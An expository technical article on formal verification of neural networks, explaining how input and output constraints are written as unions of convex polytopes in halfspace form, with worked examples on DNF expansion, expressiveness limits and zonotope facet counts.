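# Unions of convex polytopes as constraints in neural network verification, and the halfspace form

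## Networks, properties and polytopes

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving things about programs. It aims to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a chosen set. Testing cannot prove this, because the set usually contains infinitely many points, and a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on new inputs or under deliberate attack, as Liu, Strong and colleagues observe in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A verifier reasons about the whole set at once, so it needs descriptions of that set and of the acceptable outputs that a computer can work with. Each is usually described as a union of finitely many convex polytopes, which are flat-sided regions written as lists of linear inequalities, abbreviated Ax ≤ b.

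### Networks and their properties

For a verifier, a network is a function N from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ, which takes a list of n real numbers and returns a list of m. A classifier for grayscale images of 28 by 28 pixels has n = 784 and one output score for each label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. The network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, with fixed weights, and adds constants (an affine map). It then usually applies an activation function, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A network made only of affine maps and ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the network is a single affine function on each one.

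Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, use a toy network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one output, y. The first hidden neuron computes h = max(0, x₁ − x₂). The next layer computes max(0, −2h) and max(0, h), and the output is y = max(0, −2h) + 2·max(0, h). Since h is never negative, the term max(0, −2h) is always zero, and the whole network reduces to

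y = 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The input (2, 1) gives y = 2, and the input (1, 2) gives y = 0.

A property of a network N is a statement that, for all x, if the precondition holds for x, then the postcondition holds for N(x). The precondition restricts the inputs and the postcondition restricts the outputs. Such properties rarely amount to full correctness. Nobody can write a formula for "recognises cats", which is why people train a network to do it. Albarghouthi therefore argues in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) that one can only state some of the behaviour one wants or wants to rule out.

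Local robustness is the most studied property. It requires that the network's answer stay the same throughout a small neighbourhood of one input. For example, if a network labels a certain picture "dog", it must also label as "dog" every picture in which each pixel differs from the original by at most 0.1. Reachability properties, also called output-range properties, restrict the output values. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of a network that controls a vehicle's velocity and must never request a speed above the vehicle's physical maximum.

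Both examples can be written as linear inequalities. If c is the original picture, the robustness precondition is cᵢ − 0.1 ≤ xᵢ ≤ cᵢ + 0.1 for each pixel i, and the postcondition is that the score for "dog" exceeds the score for every other label. The speed limit is one inequality on one output.

### Negation and the violation set

A property is the claim that, for every input x that meets the precondition P, the network's output N(x) meets the postcondition Q. Its negation is that for some x, P holds for x and Q fails for N(x). A program can search for such an x, and the property is true exactly when none exists.

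The violation set is the set of pairs (x, y) in ℝⁿ⁺ᵐ, the joint space of inputs and outputs, for which P holds for x and Q fails for y. It does not depend on the network N, so it can include pairs that N never produces. The verifier checks whether there is an input x for which (x, N(x)) lies in the violation set.

Isac and colleagues pose the problem this way. An answer of SAT (satisfiable) means that a violation exists, and UNSAT means that none does, so the property holds. In their example, the question is whether the toy network has an input with 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2 whose output satisfies y ≤ −1. This is the violation set of the property "on this square of inputs, the output is greater than −1". The answer is UNSAT, because the output, 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂), is never negative. If the property instead required the output to stay below 1.5, the violation set would require y ≥ 1.5. The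 answer would then be SAT, because the input (2, 1) gives an output of 2.

Anyone can confirm such a counterexample by running the network on it once. An UNSAT answer can't be checked as easily, because the verifier must have ruled out every input that meets the precondition. Some tools, called falsifiers, only search for violations, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exist.

### Halfspaces, polyhedra and polytopes

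The points in the plane that satisfy the inequality 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 6 are those on the straight line 2x₁ + 3x₂ = 6 or on one side of it. Such a set is called a halfspace. In any number of dimensions, a halfspace is the set of points x with a·x ≤ b, where a is a list of coefficients and b is a number.

An intersection of finitely many halfspaces is a polyhedron, and a bounded polyhedron is a polytope. The halfspace form writes the inequalities together as Ax ≤ b, where each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one inequality and the matching entry of the vector b holds its constant. An equation can be written as two opposite inequalities. A facet is a flat face with one dimension less than the polytope, so a cube has six square facets and the facets of a polygon are its edges. A row of A need not correspond to a facet. For example, adding x₁ ≤ 5 to a description of the unit square adds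 a row but leaves the square unchanged.

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Halfspaces are convex, and the proof takes one line. If a·p ≤ b and a·q ≤ b, then for any t between 0 and 1 the point tp + (1 − t)q satisfies

a·(tp + (1 − t)q) = t(a·p) + (1 − t)(a·q) ≤ tb + (1 − t)b = b.

A segment that lies in each of several halfspaces lies in their intersection, so every polyhedron is convex as well.

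Authors disagree on whether a polytope must be bounded. In geometry it must, and *Basic Properties of Convex Polytopes* (Henk, Richter-Gebert and Ziegler, 2017) includes the condition in its definition. Liu and colleagues, writing for people who verify networks, define a polytope as an intersection of halfspaces, without requiring boundedness. The looser definition suits the field because many of its sets are unbounded, such as the set of outputs for which "dog" beats every other label, where the score for "dog" has no upper limit. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) uses the stricter sense and takes both the input set and the output set to be bounded. The difference matters most when a set is described by its corner points, because the convex hull of finitely many points is always bounded.

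### The unit square written three ways

The unit square is the set of points in the plane with both coordinates between 0 and 1. Its halfspace form has four rows, one for each edge.

| Row of A | Entry of b | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | x₁ ≤ 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | −x₁ ≤ 0, or x₁ ≥ 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | x₂ ≤ 1 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | −x₂ ≤ 0, or x₂ ≥ 0 |

The vertex form lists the four corners: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The square is their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the corners with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

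As a zonotope, the square has a centre, (½, ½), and two generators, (½, 0) and (0, ½). Its points are

(½, ½) + α₁(½, 0) + α₂(0, ½), with α₁ and α₂ each between −1 and 1.

The first generator stretches the centre into a horizontal segment of length 1, and the second sweeps that segment half a unit up and half a unit down.

All three forms show that the point (0.3, 0.8) belongs to the square, but the halfspace form requires only substitution, while the other two require finding unknown numbers. With the halfspace form, we substitute the coordinates into four inequalities, all of which hold. With the vertex form, we must find suitable weights, for example 0.2 on (0, 0), 0.5 on (0, 1) and 0.3 on (1, 1). With the zonotope, we solve for the coefficients and get α₁ = −0.4 and α₂ = 0.6, both within range.

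The square is also a box, a product of one interval per coordinate. Boxes are the simplest sets in common use. For a 28 by 28 image, the robustness precondition above is a box in 784 dimensions, with one interval per pixel and two facets per interval, or 1,568 facets in total. Every bounded polytope has both a halfspace form and a vertex form, a classical result that Henk and colleagues call the main theorem of polytope theory. Zonotopes are a narrower class, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. A triangle is not symmetric about any point, so it is a polytope but not a zonotope.

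### Unions and disjunctive normal form

Convexity limits which regions a single polytope can describe, as an L-shaped region shows. Let one rectangle be defined by 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and another by 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2. Their union, the set of points in at least one of them, is an L. The points (2, 1) and (1, 2) are in the L, but their midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), is not. Any convex set that covers the L must include that midpoint, so no single convex set describes the L exactly, however many inequalities define it.

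The smallest convex set containing the L is a pentagon, the square from 0 to 2 in both directions with the corner cut off by x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3. Its area is 3.5, while the L has area 3. If the L were a violation set and a verifier used the pentagon instead, it would miss no true violation, but it could raise a false alarm for a pair in the extra area of 0.5. A union of two rectangles avoids this problem because it covers the L exactly, and their overlap in the unit square is harmless.

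Unions arise in verification even when a property contains no "or", because negating an "and" produces an "or". For a classifier of ten digits, robustness requires the correct digit to outscore each of the other nine, so the acceptable outputs form one convex region. The property is violated if any wrong digit scores at least as high as the correct one, which makes the set of violating outputs a union of nine halfspaces.

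The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the toy network. Require its output to stay strictly between −1 and 1.5 on the square of inputs from 1 to 2. Then the violation set is

1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2 and (y ≤ −1 or y ≥ 1.5).

Here two inequalities joined by "or" sit inside a longer "and". Disjunctive normal form, DNF, puts the "or" on the outside, so that the formula becomes an "or" of "ands":

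(1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2 and y ≤ −1) or (1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2 and y ≥ 1.5).

Each bracket is now a list of linear inequalities, so it describes one convex piece, and the whole formula describes a union of two pieces. The piece with y ≥ 1.5 has five rows in halfspace form over (x₁, x₂, y): x₁ ≤ 2, −x₁ ≤ −1, x₂ ≤ 2, −x₂ ≤ −1 and −y ≤ −1.5. Any formula built from linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" has a DNF. VNN-LIB, the field's shared query format, lets users nest "and" and "or" freely. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the format formal foundations.

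Rewriting can lengthen a formula. Suppose that the L-shaped region is the set of *acceptable* outputs. A violation must lie outside both rectangles, and a point can be outside a rectangle in four ways, past any one of its edges. Multiplying out gives sixteen combinations. Some are impossible and others redundant, and five pieces are enough: left of the L, below it, beyond 2 to the right, beyond 2 at the top, or in the notch where both coordinates exceed 1. (All of these are strict inequalities, because "not ≤" means ">". A tool that stores every set as Ax ≤ b has to make some small adjustment for the missing boundary.)

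A linear program is the problem of finding the largest value of a linear function over the points that satisfy a given list of linear inequalities. Some algorithms solve this problem in time polynomial in the number of variables and inequalities. Verifiers often drop the function and check only whether any point satisfies the inequalities.

This is enough to decide the property on the toy network. Where x₁ ≥ x₂ the output is 2(x₁ − x₂), and where x₁ ≤ x₂ it is 0. Pairing each of these two linear cases with each of the two convex pieces of the violation set gives four linear programs. Three have no solution. The fourth, which combines x₁ ≥ x₂ with y ≥ 1.5, has solutions such as x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and y = 2, so the property is false and (2, 1) is a counterexample. Real verifiers are designed to avoid listing every case, because each ReLU can double the number of cases, but they also work with linear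 cases of the network and convex pieces of the violation set.

Shriver and colleagues stated the convention explicitly, assuming that the constraints on inputs and on outputs are unions of convex polytopes, each a conjunction of linear inequalities. They defended the choice by calling such unions "extremely general". That defence, and the field's habit of working this way, rest on three claims that need to be examined separately. The first is that a finite union of polytopes can express, exactly or nearly, the properties people care about. The second is that the form is tractable, which is plausible for one polytope and one linear case but much less obvious when there are many of each. The third is that Ax ≤ b is the natural way to write each polytope, even though a bounded polytope always has a vertex form too.

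## Proofs about which constraints a union of polytopes can state

The claim that unions of polytopes are "extremely general" can be made exact, and the proof is short. The regions described by joining linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" are exactly the finite unions of polyhedra, called semilinear sets. This class includes robustness with a separate bound on each pixel, speed limits, comparisons between labels, and the whole input-output behaviour of any ReLU network. It excludes round balls, products of variables, statements about how often something happens, and most statements about all future time.

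### Boolean combinations and unions of polyhedra

One direction is immediate because a finite union of polyhedra is already a formula of the required kind. Each polyhedron is an "and" of inequalities, and the union is an "or" of those.

For the other direction, we start with any formula built from linear inequalities and push each "not" inwards until it stands directly in front of an inequality. "Not (F and G)" becomes "(not F) or (not G)", and "not (F or G)" becomes "(not F) and (not G)". We can then remove each "not", because "not a·x ≤ b" means a·x > b. Next, we distribute "and" over "or", replacing "F and (G or H)" with "(F and G) or (F and H)", until every "or" is on the outside. None of these steps changes which points satisfy the formula. The result is in DNF, and each of its brackets is an intersection of finitely many halfspaces.

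The rewriting produces strict inequalities, so these polyhedra may lack part of their boundary. The definition in *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues, 2019) covers such polyhedra by allowing each halfspace to be closed or open.

Adding "there exists" and "for all" to the language does not let it define any new sets. In a list of linear inequalities, each one that involves a variable z bounds z from below or from above by a linear expression in the other variables. A suitable z exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound (strictly less, if either inequality is strict). These comparisons are linear inequalities without z. For example, "there is a z with x ≤ z and z ≤ y" means x ≤ y. Geometrically, the projection of a polyhedron is a polyhedron, and we can project a union piece by piece. "For all" reduces to "there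 exists" with a "not" on either side. *On the shatter function of semilinear set systems* (2025) gives the general theorem that a set is definable in linear arithmetic if and only if it is semilinear. *On stable semilinear sets in ordered vector spaces* (2026) gives the same equivalence for ordered vector spaces.

### Union, intersection and complement

The equivalence implies that unions of polytopes are closed under the set operations, but the number of pieces depends on the operation. If one set has p pieces and another has q, their union has at most p + q pieces. Their intersection has at most pq, because each piece of one set can overlap each piece of the other, and the combined rows of the two pieces describe that overlap.

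The complement of a single polyhedron Ax ≤ b with k rows is the union of k open halfspaces, aᵢ·x > bᵢ for i from 1 to k, because a point lies outside the polyhedron exactly when it violates at least one row. For the unit square, these halfspaces are the regions to the left, to the right, above and below, and they overlap diagonally beyond the corners. Requiring all earlier rows to hold in the i-th piece makes the pieces disjoint and still gives k of them.

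The complement of a union of p polyhedra is the intersection of their complements. If each polyhedron has k rows, this intersection can have kᵖ pieces. The L-shaped region, made of two rectangles with four rows each, gave 4² = 16 combinations before simplification.

Single polytopes are closed under intersection only, which is why negating a convex requirement usually produces a union.

### A classifier with three classes

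Suppose a classifier gives scores y₁, y₂ and y₃. The outputs that favour class 1, including ties, satisfy y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0 and y₃ − y₁ ≤ 0. In the halfspace form Ay ≤ b, the rows of A are (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), and both entries of b are zero. These outputs form one convex set, an unbounded wedge.

The outputs where another class scores higher than class 1 satisfy y₂ > y₁ or y₃ > y₁, so they form a union of two open halfspaces. No single convex set equals this union, because it contains (0, 2, −4), where class 2 scores highest, and (0, −4, 2), where class 3 scores highest, but not their midpoint (0, −1, −1), where class 1 scores highest.

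Many classifiers end with a softmax layer, which exponentiates each score and divides the results by their sum, so that the outputs add up to 1. Softmax is not piecewise linear, but it keeps the scores in the same order. A property about which label has the highest score can therefore be stated on the scores before softmax, with the same two rows.

Comparing the labels of two outputs takes more cases than comparing one output with a fixed label. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes "both outputs have the same winners" as an "or" over every non-empty set of winning labels, so that ties are included. There are seven such sets for three labels and 1,023 for ten.

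### ReLU networks stay within the class

Bollig also translates the network itself into linear arithmetic. For a neuron with weighted sum z and output y, the formula is

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z).

The formula joins the neurons of a layer with "and", and joins one layer to the next with "there exist hidden values". Translating a network into this formula takes time polynomial in the size of the network. Since the formula uses only linear inequalities, Boolean connectives and "there exists", the graph of the network (the set of all pairs (x, N(x))) is a finite union of polyhedra. The graph of the toy network has two pieces, one for each linear case.

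It follows that the image and preimage of a union of polytopes under the network are also unions of polytopes. The image of an input set P is the set of outputs y for which some x in P has (x, y) in the network's graph. To compute it, we intersect the graph with the condition "x is in P" and project onto the output coordinates. Both operations turn unions of polytopes into unions of polytopes. The preimage of an output set Q is the set of inputs that the network sends into Q. To compute it, we intersect the graph with the condition "y is in Q" and project onto the input coordinates.

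*UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the image more geometrically. An affine map sends a polytope to a polytope. Applying ReLU to one coordinate cuts a polytope into at most two parts. The part where the coordinate is positive stays where it is, and ReLU projects the rest onto the plane where the coordinate equals zero.

A single ReLU layer can turn one convex piece into a set that needs two. An example is the segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), whose points are (t, −t) for t between −1 and 1. Applying ReLU to the first coordinate maps the half with t ≤ 0 onto the vertical segment from (0, 1) to (0, 0) and leaves the other half as the sloping segment from (0, 0) to (1, −1). Applying ReLU to the second coordinate then leaves the vertical segment unchanged, since it has no negative second coordinates, and maps the sloping one onto the horizontal segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The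 image is two segments that meet at the origin. It is not convex, because it contains (0, 1) and (1, 0) but not their midpoint, (½, ½).

The inputs that ReLU maps into those two segments satisfy either x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 1, or x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 0. They also form a union of two polyhedra, but an unbounded one, because ReLU maps every point with two negative coordinates to the origin. If a network is affine on some region, with N(x) = Cx + d, then the preimage of A·N(x) ≤ b in that region is given by ACx ≤ b − Ad together with the inequalities that bound the region.

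A network with h hidden neurons has 2ʰ conceivable patterns of active and inactive neurons, but many of them never occur. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, cite evidence that the actual number of affine regions is closer to hⁿ for n inputs. In their small example with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons, they found 166 regions, compared with an estimate of 20² = 400 and about a million conceivable patterns. They also warn that a few hundred neurons can be enough to produce 100,000 to a million regions in a chosen input set.

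The result depends on the activation function. The sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. No finite union of polyhedra matches its curved graph, so Albarghouthi encloses the graph in boxes. He splits the input range at −1, 0 and 1 and allows any output between the curve's lowest and highest values on each interval, for example from 0.5 to about 0.73 for inputs between 0 and 1. The boxes include every real behaviour and some that never happen, so they can cause false alarms, as the pentagon around the L-shaped region did.

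### Constraints that relate inputs to outputs

Many properties restrict inputs and outputs separately, but others compare them, and separate lists of polytopes for x and N(x) cannot express those. Suppose a network smooths a driver's throttle command x, between 0 and 1, and must never request more throttle than the driver did. The acceptable pairs (x, y), where y = N(x), satisfy y ≤ x and form a triangle.

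No finite list of pairings "x in Pᵢ and y in Qᵢ" describes this triangle. The triangle contains infinitely many diagonal points (t, t), so at least one pairing would have to cover two of them, (s, s) and (t, t) with s < t. That pairing would also allow (s, t), where the output exceeds the input. In the joint space of x and y, the single row y − x ≤ 0 is enough. For this reason, Shriver and colleagues give the matrix A a column for each of the m outputs and each of the n inputs.

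Some properties compare two runs of a network. Bollig's version of fairness requires that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender, get the same decision. The equations xᵢ = x′ᵢ for the other features are linear, but they connect two inputs. We can express them by placing two copies of the network side by side and treating them as one network with input (x, x′) and output (N(x), N(x′)). The same approach works for monotonicity and for the equivalence of two different networks.

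These statements all have the form "for all inputs, a linear condition holds", and *Query languages for neural networks* (2024) notes that such formulas cover many verification properties. Surjectivity has a different form, since it requires that for every y there is some x with N(x) = y. Bollig shows that it is also decidable for ReLU networks, but no violation set can express it, because no single input-output pair could refute it.

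### What no finite union can state exactly

#### Euclidean balls

The robustness precondition used so far bounds the change in each pixel separately. Some attack algorithms measure the total change by Euclidean distance instead, which makes the neighbourhood a round ball. Even in the plane, a finite union of polyhedra cannot equal a disc. The boundary of such a union lies on finitely many lines, and each line meets a circle in at most two points, so the lines cannot cover the circle.

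A polygon can approximate a disc closely. A regular octagon drawn around the unit circle touches it at the middle of each edge, and its corners lie 1/cos(22.5°), about 1.082, from the centre. With 23 sides, the corners lie less than 0.01 outside the circle. An outer polygon can cause false alarms at points outside the disc. An inner polygon leaves out parts of the disc, so it can miss violations there.

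For a fixed quality of approximation, the number of facets needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Suppose a polytope contains the unit ball and lies within distance 1/cos θ of the centre (for the octagon, θ = 22.5°). Each row has the form u·x ≤ b, where u is a unit vector. Every point of the ball satisfies the row, so b ≥ 1. A ray from the centre in the direction of any unit vector v leaves the polytope at some distance r ≤ 1/cos θ. It crosses the boundary of a row there, so u·v = b/r ≥ cos θ for that row. Hence v is within angle θ of u.

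Since v was arbitrary, caps of angle θ around the facet directions must cover the whole sphere. In n dimensions one cap covers at most a fraction ½(sin θ)ⁿ⁻¹ of the sphere, so the polytope needs at least

2 / (sin θ)ⁿ⁻¹ facets.

At the octagon's quality this bound grows by a factor of about 2.6 with each extra dimension. It exceeds 11,000 in ten dimensions and 10³²⁶ for a 784-pixel image. A box around the same ball needs only 1,568 facets, but its corners lie 28 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. (The bound applies to rows over the original coordinates, and auxiliary variables can shorten descriptions.)

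#### Products of variables

Linear arithmetic allows multiplying a variable by a fixed number but not by another variable. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that fixing some coordinates of a semilinear set at values of size at most 1 leaves either no points or at least one point within a bound that doesn't depend on the values chosen. The curve xy = 1 has no such bound, because y grows without limit as x approaches 0, so the curve is not semilinear.

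Even simple properties from physics can exceed this limit. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum and should never predict an increase in energy. Kinetic energy contains the square of the angular velocity, so the postcondition is not linear. Richer logics can express it, but their satisfiability is harder to decide. He notes that the best known algorithms for polynomial inequalities take doubly exponential time in the worst case, and that functions such as cosine make satisfiability undecidable.

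#### Probabilities

A bound on a probability that the network outputs is easy to state. For example, "the predicted chance of collision is at most 0.1" is one row in the halfspace form. A bound on a probability over inputs, such as "at least 99% of the images in this box keep their label", is different because it is a claim about the volume of the violating region, and no single image can refute it.

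For a ReLU network, the violating region is still a finite union of polyhedra, and a program could in principle calculate its volume, but the constraint language cannot express a statement about that volume. *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (2026) gives the nearest formal result, which concerns averages. No formula of first-order logic over the reals, even with multiplication and a symbol for the network's function f, expresses that the integral of f from 0 to 1 equals zero.

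With softmax over two labels, label 1 has probability at least 0.9 exactly when its score exceeds the other label's by at least ln 9, which is one linear inequality. But with three labels, the same requirement has a curved boundary in the space of scores.

#### Unbounded time

A controller runs in a loop, and each state determines the next. If the system is piecewise linear, a fixed number of steps chained together behaves like one larger ReLU network, so everything above still applies. But a property that must hold at every future time involves infinitely many steps.

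The set of reachable states may then not be semilinear. In one dimension, semilinear sets are finite unions of intervals and single points, a fact that *Büchi automata recognizing sets of reals definable in first-order logic with addition* (2016) uses for sets with rational endpoints. A counter that passes through 0, 1, 2 and so on reaches infinitely many isolated points, so its reachable set is not semilinear. Fijalkow and colleagues give an example in the plane, where each step rotates a point on the unit circle by an angle that never brings it back to an earlier position. The point comes arbitrarily close to every position on the circle. The entire plane is the only topologically closed semilinear set that contains the starting point and that no step leaves.

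Some questions about unboundedly many steps can be settled with a finite description. An invariant is a set that contains the start and that no step leaves, and an invariant that avoids the bad states proves safety for all time. When each step pushes the point outwards, Fijalkow and colleagues build a semilinear invariant from the outside of a large polygon and the finitely many early positions inside it. But they also prove that no algorithm can decide, given two matrices, a start and a target, whether a semilinear invariant separates the start from the target. Vincent and Schwager compute invariant sets for particular systems controlled by ReLU networks, and report that this tends to be much harder than analysing a fixed number of steps.

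### Constraints that are expressible but long

Length is a separate problem from expressiveness. Consider k clauses, each offering two alternatives:

(x₁ ≤ 0 or x₁ ≥ 1) and … and (xₖ ≤ 0 or xₖ ≥ 1).

This formula has 2k inequalities. Its DNF has 2ᵏ brackets, one for each way of choosing one alternative from each clause. Twenty clauses give 1,048,576 brackets.

Any description of this set as a union of convex pieces needs at least 2ᵏ pieces. The 2ᵏ points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 satisfy the formula. Any two of them differ in some coordinate, where their midpoint has the value ½, which the formula forbids. A convex piece containing both points would also contain their midpoint, so each point needs its own piece.

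The complement of the same set consists of only k slabs, 0 < xᵢ < 1. The verifier therefore has to check k pieces if the original set describes the acceptable outputs, but all 2ᵏ if it describes the violations.

Sorting is a natural example of a constraint that can only be written as a long union. Bollig's specification requires the outputs to be in increasing order and to be a permutation of the inputs. Sorting applies a different linear map for each order of the inputs, and a convex piece of its graph can cover only one of these maps, so the graph for ten numbers needs 3,628,800 pieces, one for each permutation.

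The number of variables limits the growth. In the plane, h lines make at most 1 + h + h(h − 1)/2 regions, and a formula built from those lines has the same truth value throughout the interior of each region. Twenty clauses of two inequalities over two variables involve 40 lines and at most 821 regions, plus their edges and corners, so most of the million brackets in the DNF are empty or redundant. This helps with a controller that has a few inputs, but not with an image classifier that has 784.

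### Splitting only when needed

A solver can avoid writing out the DNF by using DPLL modulo theories, a standard method described by Albarghouthi that uses two programs. The first treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and looks for values that satisfy the "and/or" structure. The second uses the simplex algorithm, a classical method for linear programs, to check whether the chosen inequalities have a common solution. If they do, the search ends. Otherwise, the first program records that the combination is impossible and tries another.

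On the formula with k clauses, the solver might begin with xᵢ ≤ 0 for every i. These inequalities have a common solution, so it stops after one check. Adding the requirement 0.2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.8 makes the formula unsatisfiable, because it conflicts with both alternatives in the clause for x₁. A solver that identifies which inequalities caused each conflict can prove this from those two conflicts alone, without trying the alternatives for x₂ to xₖ. The DNF would still have 2ᵏ brackets, none of which has a solution.

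The same idea applies to the "or" inside each ReLU. Albarghouthi also presents Reluplex, an extension of the simplex algorithm. Reluplex first ignores the ReLU constraints, then repairs those that its candidate solution violates. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repeated repairs have failed. If a neuron is always active or always inactive on the inputs the precondition allows, it needs no split.

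Delayed splitting still takes exponential time in the worst case, and it helps only if the solver receives the formula with its structure intact. The method of Shriver and colleagues negates the property, converts it to DNF and creates a separate problem for each bracket, so 2ᵏ brackets become 2ᵏ problems before any solver runs.

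## Intervals and zonotopes as special cases

Shriver and colleagues support their assumption by remarking that unions of polytopes subsume intervals and zonotopes. DNNV's *Property Reduction*, a page in the documentation of a tool for running different verifiers on the same property, repeats the remark. It is correct, and a single polytope is enough, because every box and every zonotope is a convex polytope. A box in n dimensions needs only 2n inequalities, but a zonotope with a short list of generators can need hundreds of thousands.

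### Boxes

A box gives each coordinate xᵢ a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ. In halfspace form these become the inequalities xᵢ ≤ uᵢ and −xᵢ ≤ −lᵢ, so for a box in n dimensions the matrix A has 2n rows. Each row has a single non-zero entry, 1 or −1.

For the robustness precondition, where each pixel may differ by at most ε from the original picture c, the rows are xᵢ ≤ cᵢ + ε and −xᵢ ≤ ε − cᵢ. Pixel values normally must also stay between 0 and 1, but this only tightens some of the bounds. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.95 and ε is 0.1, its range is 0.85 to 1.

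*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman et al., 2018) uses a different box, meant to model changes in lighting. Any pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ may become brighter, up to 1, and all other pixels stay fixed. If δ = 0.2 and a picture has three pixels with values 0.6, 0.85 and 0.9, the first stays at 0.6, the second ranges from 0.85 to 1, and the third ranges from 0.9 to 1. The definition has two cases, pixels that are bright enough to change and pixels that aren't, but the original picture determines which case applies to each pixel, so the result is one box and not a union. One image of a handwritten 8 had 84 pixels that could change. With 64-bit numbers, that allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different pictures, all described by 84 ranges and a list of fixed values.

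### Zonotopes as images of a cube

The first section wrote the unit square as a zonotope with two generators. In general, a zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, gₚ, all vectors in ℝⁿ, consists of the points

x = c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, with every αᵢ between −1 and 1.

The coefficients (α₁, …, αₚ) range over a cube in p dimensions, and the formula is an affine map, so a zonotope is an affine image of a cube. If p is larger than n, the map flattens the cube, as a solid cube casts a flat shadow. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) writes boxes in the same way but with a diagonal generator matrix, so each generator stretches the box along one axis.

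The proof that a zonotope is a polytope uses the elimination method from the previous section. The equation for x and the bounds −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 are linear constraints on x and α together, and eliminating the α's leaves linear inequalities in x alone. The zonotope is bounded because each coordinate of x differs from that of the centre by at most the sum of the absolute values of that coordinate in the generators.

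### Inequalities from the extent along each normal

Elimination can produce many redundant rows, but the symmetry of a zonotope allows a direct calculation. Take any direction u and ask how far the zonotope extends along it. For a point of the zonotope,

u·x = u·c + α₁(u·g₁) + … + αₚ(u·gₚ).

Each term can be maximised separately, by setting αᵢ = 1 where u·gᵢ is positive and αᵢ = −1 where it is negative. The largest value is therefore u·c + Σ|u·gᵢ|, and the zonotope satisfies the inequality

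u·x ≤ u·c + Σ|u·gᵢ|.

This holds for every u, but the halfspace form needs only the directions perpendicular to a facet. At the points where u·x reaches its maximum, αᵢ is fixed at 1 or −1 for every generator with u·gᵢ ≠ 0, and only the coefficients of generators perpendicular to u can vary. These points form a facet only if the generators perpendicular to u span n − 1 dimensions. Every facet normal is therefore perpendicular to n − 1 linearly independent generators, which determine it up to length and sign.

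Althoff (2015), in *On Computing the Minkowski Difference of Zonotopes*, turns this into an algorithm. For each choice of n − 1 generators, he computes a perpendicular vector with an n-dimensional version of the cross product, adds up the extents, and writes one row for u and one for −u. (The generators must span the whole space. A flat zonotope, such as a line segment in the plane, also needs equations.)

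One example is the zonotope in the plane with centre 0 and generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Here n − 1 = 1, so each generator gives one normal and one pair of rows.

| Generator along the edge | Normal u | Extent along u | Pair of rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | −2 ≤ y ≤ 2 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | −2 ≤ x − y ≤ 2 |

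The result is |x| ≤ 2, |y| ≤ 2 and |x − y| ≤ 2. These six rows describe a hexagon with corners (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, −2), (−2, −2), (−2, 0) and (0, 2). Althoff uses the same hexagon as an example, centred at (1, 1). Moving the centre changes b but not A, so his version is −1 ≤ x ≤ 3, −1 ≤ y ≤ 3 and −2 ≤ x − y ≤ 2.

### How many rows a zonotope needs

There are C(p, n − 1) ways to choose n − 1 generators out of p, and each gives at most two facets. A zonotope with p generators in n dimensions therefore has at most

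2·C(p, n − 1) facets.

For the hexagon this is 2·C(3, 1) = 6. For a box, p = n and the formula correctly gives 2n. For 20 generators in ten dimensions, it gives 2·C(20, 9) = 335,920. That zonotope's generator form takes 210 numbers (a centre and 20 generators, with ten coordinates each), while its halfspace form can take about 3.7 million. If the number of generators stays at twice the dimension, each extra dimension nearly quadruples the bound.

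Althoff gives 2·C(p, n − 1) as the exact number of facets after parallel generators are merged. This is correct in the plane but can be too high in higher dimensions. For example, if the hexagon's three generators lie in the horizontal plane of ℝ³ and a vertical one is added, the result is a hexagonal prism with eight facets, but the formula gives 2·C(4, 2) = 12. The formula overcounts because any two of the horizontal generators give the same vertical normal. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) correctly states the number as an upper bound.

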